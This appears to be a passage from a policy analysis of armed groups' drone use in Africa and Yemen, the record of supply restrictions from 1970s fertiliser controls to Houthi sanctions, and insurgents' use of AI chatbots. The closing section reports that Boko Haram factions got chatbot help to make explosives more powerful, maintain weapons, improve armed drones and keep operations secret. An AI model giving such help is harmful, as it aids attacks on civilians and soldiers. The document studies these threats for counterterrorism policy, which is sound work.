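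The panel described what the weapon could do but presented no evidence that any particular Kargu had selected its own target in battle. It also did not say how many Kargus were used or how many people they killed. The manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator has to choose the target before the drone attacks. Nobody has published flight records or video that would settle the question, so autonomous use seems to have been possible but remains unproved.

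The Libyan case is also an imperfect example of non-state use, because the forces using the Kargu belonged to the government that the UN recognised, although militias did much of its fighting. It still shows that irregular fighters can get a weapon with autonomous functions without manufacturing anything, provided a state is willing to break an arms embargo to supply them.

### Nigeria, where a group arms drones it did not make

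Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which split from the Nigerian group Boko Haram, has no state sponsor. According to research summarised in HSToday's *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones*, groups without one resemble Mexican drug cartels more than they resemble the Houthis. They use commercial drones, decentralised supply chains and improvised modifications, and mostly drop or deliver explosives over short distances.

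The earliest reports of ISWAP using drones for reconnaissance date from about 2020. In April 2023 the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, reported in *ISWAP’s use of tech could prolong Lake Chad Basin violence* that the group was testing how much delivery drones could carry and how far they could fly, and warned that attacks might be close. The first attack came about twenty months later, on 24 December 2024, when ISWAP sent four armed drones against an army base at Wajiroko in north-eastern Nigeria as part of a coordinated assault. At least five soldiers were injured, according to the institute's *Lake Chad Basin insurgents raise the stakes with weaponised drones*. The delay, and the arrival of Islamic State trainers shortly before the attack, suggest that access to drones was not what held the group back.

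No documented ISWAP attack has used more than four drones, well below the 13 that attackers sent against two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. Later reports describe drones as part of larger operations. Solano (2026), in *Drone Terror Rising*, writes that they played a key role when the group launched four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces in October 2025. ADF's *ISWAP Turns to Armed Drones* (2026) reports that armed drones attacked troops advancing on one of the group's hideouts in January 2026.

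Recorded ISWAP drone attacks are still few. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports that Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), which records political violence worldwide, had counted ten of them by March 2026, along with six cases of surveillance. By mid-November the count had reached 15 attacks, or fewer than one a month since Wajiroko.

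Deaths from drones are harder to establish. The BBC's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* quotes an ACLED analyst as saying that only one ISWAP drone attack was known to have hit civilians, killing two herders and injuring another person in northern Cameroon in June 2025. Military deaths from drones are hard to separate from those caused by ground assaults. AFP's *Nigeria, Sahel militants embrace DIY drone warfare* describes an attack that killed 25 Cameroonian soldiers. An intelligence report suggested that the militants might have used armed drones, but they had also disguised themselves as herders and entered a nearby town on market day, so drones may have caused few of the deaths.

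In November 2026 the Institute for Security Studies published *Wiring the insurgency*, a study of ISWAP's technology based on interviews with former fighters and security officials. Two news stories give different impressions of the study. *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, says that ISWAP has gone from looting drones to making them "on a commercial scale". *Nigeria* (2026), a story from the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times carried by AllAfrica, describes purpose-built workshops on islands in Lake Chad that produce explosives and fit them to commercial DJI drones.

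The second description is more specific, and the Associated Press story also mentions commercial drones fitted with explosives. The group seems to make only the bomb, and the aircraft comes from a factory in China. The phrase "homemade drones" is therefore misleading to anyone judging whether a supply cut would work. Neither story gives a monthly output, but 15 recorded attacks in about two years do not suggest a large one.

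The workshops' origins predate the drones. ISWAP's predecessors looted equipment from a government technical college in Bama in 2013, much as the Islamic State took over a college and factories around Mosul a year later. The wider Islamic State network now supplies money and technical guidance. It also pays ISWAP's fighters fixed prices for the weapons and military equipment they capture, as allAfrica (2026) reports from the institute's research. Dass adds that the group has captured some drones from government forces, so its supplies come from military bases as well as shops.

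Taiwo Adebayo, who wrote the institute's study, told the Associated Press that insurgents now share the state's advantage of bombing from the air. That seems too strong for ISWAP, which has so few recorded attacks. The researcher Vincent Foucher told DW after an earlier round of attacks that the group's use of drones was symbolic. Foucher's view is perhaps more accurate for now, though commanders who have to guard their bases against drones every night might disagree.

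### Mali, where training came from another war

Mali's insurgents have used drones far more often. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, and the Azawad Liberation Front, a mainly Tuareg separatist group, are both fighting the military government. Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) obtained unpublished ACLED data on both groups for a Reuters investigation, *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*. JNIM carried out 187 drone attacks between 2023 and mid-November 2026, and the separatists and their predecessors carried out 48, for a total of 235 across four West African countries.

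JNIM first attempted a drone attack in September 2023, when one of its quadcopters dropped two bombs on a rival militia and neither exploded. This early failure fits the adoption curve. JNIM then averaged about five attacks a month, well below the Islamic State's monthly peak of 60 to more than 100. However, JNIM's campaign has lasted over three years, while the Islamic State's collapsed within one.

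Earlier counts were much lower. Dass reported at least 17 armed drone attacks by JNIM and at least 12 by the separatists as of October 2025, while The Guardian reported more than 100 JNIM cases in March 2026. Such a large jump in five months is hard to believe, so the sources must have counted differently, and comparing their totals would greatly exaggerate the growth.

The separatists' spokesman told Reuters that Ukrainians gave members a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, and that a dedicated drone unit first used one-way attack drones about ten months later, in the July 2024 battle of Tinzaouaten against Malian and Russian forces. Ukraine's foreign ministry has rejected accusations that it supports illegal armed groups in the region. If the spokesman's account is right, a month of teaching and less than a year of preparation were enough, which is quick compared with ISWAP's progress or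 the decade Hezbollah needed.

Knowledge may then have moved from the separatists to JNIM. Dass reports that Colonel Hussein Ghulam, who had links to the separatists' drone operations, joined JNIM in mid-2024, and that JNIM's drone activity rose afterwards. Reuters could not establish whether JNIM had benefited from the Ukrainian training. The timing fits Chávez and Swed's finding about ties. But drone use was spreading quickly across the region anyway, and it is difficult to separate one defector's effect from that trend.

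Reuters also could not find out where either group got its drones. Experts told its reporters that the groups bought commercial models, smuggled them into the desert and refitted them for war. If so, these groups too are arming or modifying aircraft that others made, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

Some of the attacks have been significant. In February 2025 the separatists used a surveillance drone in an operation that brought down an army helicopter. When both groups attacked together in April 2026, they filmed drones striking Russian vehicles and narrowly missing a jet, and they seized several towns and bases. But the offensive's best-known victim, the defence minister, died in a suicide car bombing. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe one drone strike that hit three men identified as Russians. There is no reliable total for deaths from drones. ACLED counts attacks rather than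 aircraft, so its figures do not show the most drones that either group has used at once.

In neighboring Niger, an Islamic State affiliate used one-way attack drones in a May 2025 attack on military positions at Eknewan that killed 64 soldiers. This is the highest death toll among the African attacks in which Dass mentions armed drones, but Dass does not say how many of the deaths the drones caused.

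*Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen 2026), a review for the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, concludes that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage and that governments will need several layers of defence. The claim that these groups have an advantage is convincing relative to ten years ago, when they had no aircraft, but less so relative to their enemies, since at least 31 African states now have drones too.

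| Users | Source of the drones | Most drones documented in one attack | Attacks or launches | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houthis | Finished weapons, then assembly from imported parts | At least 28 (March 2024) | Over 1,000 drones and missiles by 2024 | Few documented from drones alone; no reliable total |
| Tripoli government's forces, Libya (Kargu only) | Finished weapons from Turkey | Not established | Not established | Not established |
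| ISWAP | Commercial and captured drones, armed in workshops | 4 (December 2024) | 15 attacks, 2024 to November 2026 | Two civilians (June 2025); no reliable total for soldiers |
| JNIM | Probably commercial drones, refitted | Not established | 187 attacks, 2023 to November 2026 | No reliable total |
| Azawad Liberation Front and predecessors | Probably commercial drones, refitted | Not established | 48 attacks, to November 2026 | No reliable total |

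### What the workshops still have to import

None of these groups is known to make every part of a drone itself. Dass reports that terrorist groups increasingly use 3D printers to modify drones and to make parts they cannot get elsewhere. Printing lets them manufacture a little more of the aircraft, but they still get the engine and electronics from other sources. Dass also reports that al-Shabaab has recruited engineers and begun designing printed components, though it had not yet used an armed drone when Dass wrote.

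Even Hamas, which had the strongest reasons to become self-sufficient, still depended on imported components and raw materials to make its rockets. Israel's blockade of Gaza made it hard to bring in finished weapons, so Iran ran courses lasting months for Hamas engineers, who returned with designs and knowledge of how to find materials. Hamas then built its own longer-range rockets around 2012, and later a small drone suited to Gaza's short distances.

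Russell's premise that large numbers need industry holds up fairly well, as long as "industry" includes factories that sell to the public. But these cases undermine the idea that a group must control the factory or persuade a government to open one for it. The Century Foundation's study describes supply networks with no clear points of failure, in which goods move by another route when sanctions or export controls close one. Yet it also describes China as fast becoming the world's choke point for drones, because so many of the engines and components come from there. Both can be true if the goods can be stopped effectively only inside China, before they enter world trade, which the Chinese government would have to want to do.

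Supply probably isn't yet the main limit on the smaller groups. Drones are cheap, and a group that makes one attack a month could replace its losses from a few shops. Abdi Guled, a Horn of Africa analyst whom Dass interviewed, thought the quality of the weapons and the small payloads limited the damage. More drones of the same kind would allow more attacks but wouldn't make each one much more destructive.

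### Autonomy in the weapons

None of these groups is confirmed to have used a weapon that selected and attacked its own target. Remote pilots seem to have flown most of the drones in the African attacks. The Houthis' long-range drones can fly without a pilot, but people choose the destination beforehand, so these drones are closer to slow missiles than to autonomous weapons. In 2025, the Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* still treated AI-assisted targeting by terrorists as a future possibility.

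News reports can make these weapons sound more autonomous than the evidence shows. Corey-Boulet and colleagues open with a quadcopter that "locks on" to a Russian vehicle in Mali before diving at it. Tracking software could do that once a pilot had picked the vehicle, but so could a skilled pilot without it. Dass mentions "drone swarms" in Syria, a phrase writers often use for several drones arriving together, whether or not the drones coordinate. Dass also reports that the Islamic State's factories experimented with autonomous car bombs, which is evidence of interest but not of a working weapon. The Institute for Security Studies found the broader use of AI in ISWAP's operations unconfirmed, leaving aside any use of chatbots that individual members may make.

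Jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, which gives attackers a reason to let software complete the attack. The Malian separatists, and according to Dass several other groups in the Sahel, have instead begun using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, a method that came from the war in Ukraine. The cable keeps a human pilot in control despite the jamming, which weakens this reason for autonomy. Each drone still needs a pilot, but ISWAP needs only four pilots for an attack with four drones.

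Outsiders may not notice quickly if this changes. A drone can leave the same wreckage and much the same video whether a pilot or a targeting program directs it, and a group may falsely claim to have targeting software or conceal that it does. Experts still disagree about the Kargu, even though it has a known manufacturer and published specifications. A quadcopter modified in a local workshop would be much harder to judge.

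## What happened when supply was restricted, 1970s to 2026

If Russell is right, cutting off industrial supply would cap what armed groups can do. Nobody has tried this with autonomous weapons, and no treaty yet lets inspectors into drone factories, but governments have restricted other supplies for more than fifty years. They have limited fertiliser sales in Northern Ireland and Afghanistan, imports into Gaza, and sales of explosives ingredients in Europe. More recently, a drone company blocked flights over a war zone, China controlled drone exports, and the United States imposed sanctions on the Houthis' suppliers. Attacks continued in every case, but the restrictions may still have had some effect.

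A supply cut can have four effects. It can delay attacks until the group finds another source, after which they return to their old level. It can make attacks require more money, time or people. It can lower the quality of the weapons, so that more of them fail or each does less damage. Or it can put a ceiling on quantity that the group cannot exceed however long it has to adapt. Russell's argument depends on a ceiling, which exists only if supply is already the binding constraint or becomes it after the cut, and the group finds no replacement. The other three effects can still save lives, especially if the police use the extra time.

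### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Governments usually restrict ordinary products when attacks are rising. If attacks would have kept rising anyway, a restriction that prevents some of them can still look useless. Suppose a group carried out 100 attacks last year and would have carried out 200 this year, but a new control held it to 150. A before-and-after comparison would show a 50% increase, even though the control prevented 50 attacks. A restriction can also look effective when it isn't, because violence that has just peaked tends to fall whatever the government does.

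Governments also seldom restrict supply without sending troops, arresting people or building fences in the same months, so the effect of the restrictions is hard to isolate. Someone who tries to buy materials, fails and gives up leaves no record to count. Seizures are a poor substitute for counting these failed attempts because they rise both when enforcement improves and when more material is moving.

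The best remedy is to compare what the restriction affected with something similar that it didn't affect. This is possible in only a few of the cases below.

### Fertiliser in Northern Ireland

As the Provisional IRA lost access to commercial explosives in early 1972, it turned to substitutes within months. That June, a minister told the House of Lords that strict controls and army pressure on smuggling had led the group to use alternatives with lawful civilian uses, according to Parliament's official record (Hansard, 1972). In the Commons, a minister said that terrorist organisations had by then used about 19,000 pounds of explosive material that year and that two everyday products made up roughly two-thirds of it (Hansard, 1972).

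The UK government (1972) responded in May with regulations restricting the two substitutes. Nobody could make, sell or acquire them without a licence from 1 June, or possess them without one after 30 June. The minister in the Commons already expected that the bombers might turn to something else.

The bombers still obtained large amounts of the controlled fertiliser. Security forces seized 30,623 pounds of it in 1973 and 19,384 pounds in 1974, according to Hansard (1975). The 1973 figure is more than twice the weight of both products used in bombs in the first five months of 1972. Merlyn Rees, the minister responsible for Northern Ireland, could not estimate how much the bombers had used in those two years or say exactly where it came from. The fall in seizures could mean that less fertiliser was in circulation or that soldiers found less of it.

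Police recorded about 1,400 explosions in 1972, under 1,000 in 1973 and about 700 in 1974. But recorded shootings fell more steeply, from over 10,000 in 1972 to about 5,000 in 1973, which fertiliser controls can't explain. At the end of July 1972, only weeks after the controls began, the army retook the districts of Belfast and Londonderry that the IRA had closed to it. That operation probably explains more of the decline in bombings than the controls do.

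Northern Ireland's fertiliser controls did not permanently limit the size of bombs. In June 1996 the IRA destroyed part of central Manchester with a bomb of about 1.5 tonnes. A minister confirmed in December 1992 that shops in England could legally sell stronger fertilisers than Northern Ireland allowed (Hansard 1992), which left an obvious gap in the controls. The controls may have made each bomb more expensive or less reliable, but we can't tell from the figures for seizures and explosions.

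The UK government's *Control of explosives precursors in Northern Ireland*, guidance that took effect on 8 June 2026, still maintains controls dating from the 1970s. Even if these controls don't stop the supply of precursors, they make unlicensed possession a crime, so the police can arrest someone before a bomb is built.

### Afghanistan's ban

Afghanistan banned a fertiliser in early 2010 because the Taliban were using it in roadside bombs. Newsday's *Afghanistan bans fertilizer chemical used in bombs* reports that the government expected the ban to make it harder for the Taliban to replenish their supplies. An American think tank said at the time that the fertiliser was in more than 90% of homemade bombs.

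Afghanistan produced very little of the fertiliser. Most of it came from Pakistan, where it remained legal and factories made about 600,000 tons a year, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistani fertilizer grows both Taliban bombs and Afghan crops*. More than 14,500 bomb attacks in 2012 used about 200 tons, and coalition forces seized another 140. The bombs therefore used about one ton for every 3,000 that Pakistan made, so smuggling 1% of its output across the border would have supplied thirty times as much as they used.

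A control at the factory might have worked better. The Los Angeles Times' *Pakistani smugglers supplying Afghan bombmakers* (2010) describes American talks with Pakistan about replacing the product with another fertiliser that is much harder to misuse. A Pakistani official objected that the change would cost the only manufacturer hundreds of thousands of dollars, a tiny sum compared with the cost of the war. So there was a single point where supply could be restricted, but it was in a country whose government had other priorities. Two years later Lieutenant General Michael Barbero, who led the Pentagon's work against such bombs, complained that Pakistani producers had made only minor changes to packaging and tracking.

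Barbero also said that the banned fertiliser was still in more than 70% of roadside bombs used against coalition troops (Express Tribune, 2012). The change from 90% to 70% cannot be attributed to the ban, because the two figures come from different people who may have counted different bombs. Seizures of bomb materials of all kinds rose from 30 tons in 2009 to 444 tons in 2012. Meanwhile, the United States sent about 30,000 extra troops, who could search more places but also gave the bombers more targets.

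GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found in 2012 that the State Department had no comprehensive way to track whether its efforts in Pakistan were reducing the threat from bombs. In related testimony, GAO said the obstacles to these efforts included a long history of cross-border smuggling, available substitutes, supplies from other neighbouring countries and delays to Pakistan's own plan.

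The ban did affect people who obeyed it. IWPR, an organisation that trains and publishes local journalists, spoke to a trader who had stopped selling the fertiliser, and farmers reported damaged crops. But a provincial agriculture official said the ban had made no difference to farming.

### Gaza's import limits and rocket production

Israel and Egypt greatly tightened restrictions on Gaza after Hamas took control in June 2007. From mid-2010 Israel allowed in all goods except those it classed as dual-use, according to the *Monthly Humanitarian Bulletin* (2015) from OCHA, the United Nations humanitarian office. OCHA has also reported that this category covered basic building materials and affected some medical equipment, which held up home repairs and hospital work. Israel relaxed some limits from 2021, but others remained (OCHA (2023)).

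Few armed groups have faced border controls as tight as Hamas has in Gaza. Smuggling continued anyway, and it grew after an ally of Hamas won Egypt's presidency in 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Hamas amassed thousands of rockets to strike at Israel* (2021). After the Egyptian army removed him in 2013, Egypt closed hundreds of smuggling tunnels, and Gaza's own weapons industry expanded.

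The figures below are rounded Israeli counts for the first three wars, and for 2021 the total in Fox News' *Israel conflict*.

| War | Rockets and mortar shells fired | Length in days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2009 | About 750 | 22 | 34 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 190 |
| 2014 | About 4,500 | 50 | 90 |
| 2021 | Over 4,000 | 11 | Over 360 |

The daily rate in 2021 was about ten times the rate in the first war. How many rockets a group fires depends on its plans as well as its stocks, so these numbers don't measure production directly. Still, the 2021 war came about eight years after the tunnel closures, long enough to use up old stock or replace it. Any limit on how many rockets the groups in Gaza could obtain was above 4,000. The Wilson Center's *Iran Transfers Rockets to Palestinian Groups* also reports that smuggling became more difficult and that the groups' capabilities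 improved anyway.

By Israeli counts, more than 600 of the projectiles fired in 2021 fell short and landed inside Gaza, which is better evidence of lower quality. Each of these wars killed fewer than 20 civilians in Israel, but shelters and, from 2011, Israeli interceptor missiles explain much of that, so the low death toll is weak evidence about the effect of import limits.

The restrictions may also have limited the size of Hamas's arsenal. Before October 2023, outside estimates gave Hezbollah well over 100,000 rockets, several times as many as Hamas. Both groups had Iranian help and controlled territory, but Hezbollah could receive finished weapons overland through Syria. Hezbollah also had more money and much more space, so the blockade can't explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that a restriction can have some effect even while the number of rockets rises.

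*Security, Trade, and Political Violence* (Amodio, Baccini and Di Maio, 2017) examined Israel's limits on dual-use imports to the West Bank, which it began to enforce strictly in 2008. Some industries depended heavily on the restricted materials and others hardly used them, so the researchers could compare places where the limits did more or less economic damage. Output and wages fell in the industries that relied on these materials, and political violence became more likely in places where many people worked in those industries.

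This design accounts for a possible general rise in violence, which would affect both kinds of place. But it covers many kinds of political violence, so it can't show whether the limits made bombs harder to build. The limits may have caused harm by making people more willing to fight, even as they reduced people's means to do so. This greater willingness would be a fifth effect, working against the other four.

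### Explosives ingredients in the European Union

European attackers have mostly been individuals or small cells, so the European Union's rules target retail sales. After the first common rules took effect in 2013 and 2014, the public could buy less of the restricted products, and governments received more reports of suspicious purchases and thefts. But after the 2015 Paris and 2016 Brussels attacks, the European Commission said that explosives ingredients were still too easily available (*Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209*, 2018).

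Stricter rules followed in 2019. They limit what members of the public may buy and require sellers to report suspicious transactions. Countries that still offer licences must first screen applicants, including for a criminal record (EUbusiness). Sellers check customers, much as companies do when they screen DNA orders. The rules still differ between countries. Some ban all sales to private buyers, while others issue licences, which Portugal does for only one product.

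Nobody has shown how many attacks these rules prevented. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) describes an evaluation that included a public consultation from March to June 2025, but the Commission had published no result there by November 2025. Death tolls from individual attacks don't help much in measuring the rules' effect. A bomber killed 22 people in Manchester in May 2017, while a bomb at Parsons Green station in London four months later only partly exploded and killed nobody. Both bombers were subject to the same national rules, so the rules can't explain the difference.

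An attacker who can't get explosives can also choose another method. In July 2016 a man killed 86 people in Nice with a lorry. Someone who counted only bombings might conclude that the controls had worked in a year when total deaths rose.

### DJI's no-fly zone

Unlike a fertiliser manufacturer, a drone company can change its product through software after it has been sold. In late February 2017 DJI introduced no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria, according to VICE News' *ISIS will no longer be able to use DJI drones as weapons*. In May the company announced that owners would have to activate their drones through its website. Drones that weren't activated would fly no more than 50 metres from the operator and 30 metres above the ground, without live video.

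A bomber drone with those limits would be nearly useless. If the no-fly zones had grounded most of the Islamic State's fleet, bombings should have dropped in March, but the campaign peaked in the spring, after the zones began. Rassler mentions reports that the group got round a similar block over Mosul, but is not sure that its methods worked. The group also flew home-built aircraft, which DJI could not restrict.

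DJI's measures may have made the group spend more time on each drone, or kept the peak in attacks lower than it would have been. Nobody has published how many flights failed because of the measures, which is the figure needed to judge their effect. By September, when drone attacks had almost stopped, the group had also lost Mosul and many of its drone specialists.

Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* reports that DJI has since stopped preventing flights over airports and military bases in the United States. Hunterbrook has ties to an investment fund, so it may have a financial interest in the story, but DJI announced the change itself. Governments that rely on a company's voluntary safeguard can lose it if the company changes its policy.

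### China's export controls

China is best placed to restrict the supply of small drones because its factories make so many of the drones and parts. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for certain drones and related equipment, and banned exports of other civilian drones for military purposes. A year later it dropped temporary limits on some consumer models but kept the ban on sales for military or terrorist use.

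Ukrainian manufacturers complained of delays and higher prices, which fits the idea that controls raise costs. The controls did not cap production in Ukraine, which made more than a million drones in 2024 using many Chinese parts. But Ukraine is a state with a large budget, and an armed group might cope less well with delays and higher prices.

There is little sign in Africa that China's export controls on drones have limited armed groups' use of them. JNIM attempted its first drone attack in Mali in September 2023, the month the controls began, and had carried out 187 by mid-November 2026. The controls weren't designed to stop someone from buying a few consumer drones from a shop in another country. They may have made JNIM's drones more expensive, but the drones cost a few hundred dollars each, so the group could probably afford an increase.

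For larger buyers, much depends on how strictly China enforces its own rules. The Maritime Executive's *Houthi forces are importing drone parts and supplies from China* reports that Chinese parts were intercepted and that a Chinese diplomat said his country strictly controls goods with possible military uses. The United States has accused China at the Security Council of supplying the Houthis with such goods, and China has denied it (United Nations). Goods can reach Yemen through several dealers without any official's approval, so seized parts show a gap in enforcement but don't show that the Chinese government wanted it.

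### Sanctions and seizures against the Houthis

The Houthis have faced a United Nations arms embargo since 2015, as well as naval patrols, cargo inspections, air strikes and financial sanctions. In September 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned 32 people and organisations and identified four ships, in what it called its largest action against the group (US Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Houthi Illicit Revenue and Procurement Networks*, 2025). It sanctioned another 21 people and organisations in January 2026 (The New Arab, *US Treasury announces new sanctions targeting Houthi funding networks*, 2026).

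The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains* concludes that attempts to reduce the group's capabilities seem to bring only "temporary dips". It attributes much of this resilience to the group's shift from importing finished weapons to assembling them from imported parts.

Much of the enforcement was weak, so this is not a fair test of what a determined effort could do. Warships from more than 15 countries patrolled the Red Sea during the Houthis' attacks on shipping, but several American and European officials said their orders didn't cover smuggling. Yemeni soldiers sometimes went without pay for months. In the desert district of al-Abr, officers used to share warnings with colleagues in neighbouring Marib province, which led to several large seizures. Then a reorganisation between 2020 and 2022 removed many of the people who knew one another, and the cooperation collapsed.

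Enforcement improved in 2025, somewhat by accident. American and Israeli strikes had damaged the ports that the Houthis control, and the United States had designated the group a terrorist organisation, so many shipping companies sent their containers to government-held Aden instead. Officials there intercepted dozens of shipments between July and October, including one of 44 containers. The Maritime Executive's *UN Report Details Houthis' Attack Capabilities* (2025) reports that the UN panel of experts attributed most of the rise in seizures to this diversion and judged that sanctions had done relatively little to stop the group from buying equipment. This suggests that control of the ports matters more than a list of banned companies.

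The effect varies with the kind of weapon. Since 2015 international forces have seized some 40,000 to 50,000 rifles, rocket launchers and other weapons bound for the Houthis. The group still reportedly has enough small arms to sell some to Somalia, so there is no sign that the seizures have capped its supply of them. Around 2020 investigators could recognise missiles, drones and landmines assembled in Yemen because the workmanship was worse than in earlier Iranian models. This is one of the clearer examples of restricted supply lowering quality, although the shift to local production also had other causes and the workmanship has probably improved since.

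Advanced missiles come closest to showing a limit on what non-state groups can build. The Houthis still rely on Iran for designs and guidance systems, but Iran buys parts from many countries. Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in 2024 and 2025. The National's *Houthis expanding weapons cache with drones and missiles from Iran* (2026) reports that only 5% came from Iran and the rest from 16 other countries and territories. Labels on the parts used Iranian missile names. A sponsor can therefore buy parts for a group, and sanctions on the group's own dealers don't affect those purchases.

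Iran's supply line to the Houthis came under severe pressure in March 2026. The Stimson Center noted that Bandar Abbas, the Iranian port many shipments left from, was under sustained bombardment, and that Yemeni forces had made three interceptions in less than 20 days. It argued that the Houthis' local production still needed imported components at every level. If so, a long enough interruption should reduce the number of attacks.

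That reduction had not appeared by autumn. *Yemen's Houthis look to build ballistic missiles with more Chinese supplies* (Metz, 2026) reports that in October, Houthi strikes on Riyadh's international airport killed at least 18 people in about a week. On 19 November, Reuters' *Factbox-Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia* (2026) described an intensifying campaign against airports, oil facilities and offices. The Stimson Center's reasoning could still be right, because the Houthis could draw on stocks built up over years, and a Saudi-backed offensive in September had given them a new reason to use them. A supply cut can take a long time to limit the largest attack a group can launch, as in the example of the group that saves its drones for three months.

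The Houthis were also looking for other suppliers. Metz describes a Conflict Armament Research study of two shipments from China that Yemeni authorities had intercepted. The shipments contained parts for a version of an advanced Iranian missile with a range of about 2,000 kilometres. Fabian Hinz, an analyst at the organisation, said the parts had no ordinary civilian use and that their manufacturer would have needed information about the missile's design. The lack of a civilian use makes these parts easier to control than most of the group's imports, because a customs officer who recognises them doesn't have to work out whether they are meant for a weapon.

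Most of the group's other imports are harder to classify as military or civilian. The UN panel warned that customs categories often can't separate goods with military potential from similar civilian ones, according to Khabar Agency's *تقرير فريق الخبراء الأممي* (2026), a Yemeni news report on the panel's latest findings. The panel compared Yemen's imports in 2014 and 2024 to look for unusual changes, but accepted that such changes are only a warning sign. It also asked governments to protect civilian and humanitarian imports, a serious concern in a country as poor as Yemen. The article also reports that local weapons production has expanded since 2018 and 2019 despite the restrictions.

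### Small cells and groups with territory

A lone attacker needs so little material that a limit on total supply will hardly matter, especially where 600,000 tons are produced next door, as in Afghanistan's case. But a lone attacker usually has no smuggling network or sponsor, may not know how to adapt to a different material, and risks being reported to the police with every purchase. Controls on individual sales should therefore affect lone attackers and small cells more than limits on volume do.

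Such reports help only if someone follows them up. As the theory predicts, a small purchase from abroad exposed Anders Behring Breivik, and Norwegian customs passed his name to the security service in late 2010. The service had not investigated him by July 2011, when he killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo and 69 more in a shooting on an island.

Groups with territory or a sponsor need tonnes of material, which should make them easier to notice, but they can pay smugglers, store goods for years and train people to make what they can no longer import. Hamas and the Houthis did this with Iranian help. The IRA had no government behind it at the start and held no territory, but it still found replacements within months, probably because it had experienced engineers and supporters on both sides of the Irish border.

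The restrictions so far seem more likely to stop an isolated person who wants one bomb than an organisation that wants thousands of rockets. If so, this weakens Russell's argument, because he accepts that small attacks will get through but claims that very large ones can be prevented. Restrictions seem to work reasonably well against large organisations only when the goods are specialised, as with missile guidance, and come from few producers. A drone swarm that depends on special-purpose chips might be similarly easy to restrict, while one built from ordinary camera drones would be harder, as in the fertiliser cases.

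## Armed groups that use AI as an adviser, 2023 to 2026

Supply controls seem to work best against isolated people, partly because someone who loses access to one material may not know how to use another. An AI adviser could supply that knowledge. It could also help an organised group use its existing weapons more effectively. Until 2026 outsiders knew little about whether armed groups used AI as an adviser, because most of the evidence came from propaganda and online forums.

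The fullest account is a study of Nigerian insurgents published on 10 July 2026 by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. The study uses "Boko Haram" for two rival factions, ISWAP and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). Former members of both said their factions had used commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

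Juelich's doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Turbulence and Stability* (2024), examined how civilians cooperate with the same insurgency. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she says that she has worked on the case for almost a decade and that getting people to talk still takes a lot of trust. That trust probably made the interviewees more candid, but it also means they are not a random sample of fighters, and all of them had left the group.

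The interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, according to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, but those seem to be the years the interviewees described. Only one former fighter could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP story. The chatbots in these accounts were therefore much weaker than those available when the study appeared.

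### Trainers and AI units

Both Boko Haram factions, ISWAP and JAS, learned to use AI chatbots from outsiders. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a session in 2023 or 2024 at which dozens of ISWAP members watched foreign trainers demonstrate the software on a big screen. The trainers probably belonged to the wider Islamic State network. HSToday reports that another session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters from across ISWAP's territory. JAS members said they had also received training, through different jihadist contacts.

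The Islamic State also supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI moves between groups by the same routes as weapons and drone skills. This agrees with Chávez and Swed's finding about ties between groups, and with the UN experts' report of Islamic State drone trainers in the Lake Chad basin.

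Both factions then set up special units to question the chatbots. ASIS International gives their size as five to 20 people. In *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), Dominican Republic Post's reprint of an Al Jazeera report, a former JAS commander described a unit of 23 working in a solar-powered room. The staff included engineers, weapons specialists and bomb-makers. Ordinary fighters mostly could not use the tools, so they sent questions to their commanders or the unit and received answers back.

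Aum Shinrikyo also restricted its weapons work to a trusted few, which excluded its best-qualified members. The Boko Haram factions, by contrast, seem to have included their specialists.

The units also help with the learning processes in Jackson's research, particularly interpretation and storage, where Aum failed. Juelich told AFP that fighters had long used the internet, and that chatbots added step-by-step instructions and the chance to ask specific questions. Someone who can describe a failure and ask about its causes gets help with interpretation as well as acquisition. The units also improve storage, because their accounts, equipment and trained staff remain when one member dies or defects.

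### Expertise and materials

The interviewees said AI helped them identify captured equipment, fix weapons and plan before attacks. It suggested changes of tactics during fighting, and they used it afterwards to review what had gone wrong. They also asked it about logistics and about keeping their operations secret. For each main use, the table shows what the advice replaced and what the group still had to find for itself.

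| Reported use | Expertise the advice replaced or added to | What the group still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying captured hardware and maintaining specialised firearms | An armourer's training | The captured weapons |
| Making explosive devices more powerful | An experienced bomb-maker's knowledge | Ingredients, a workshop and people to assemble the devices |
| Improving armed drones | A technician's skill | Drones and munitions |
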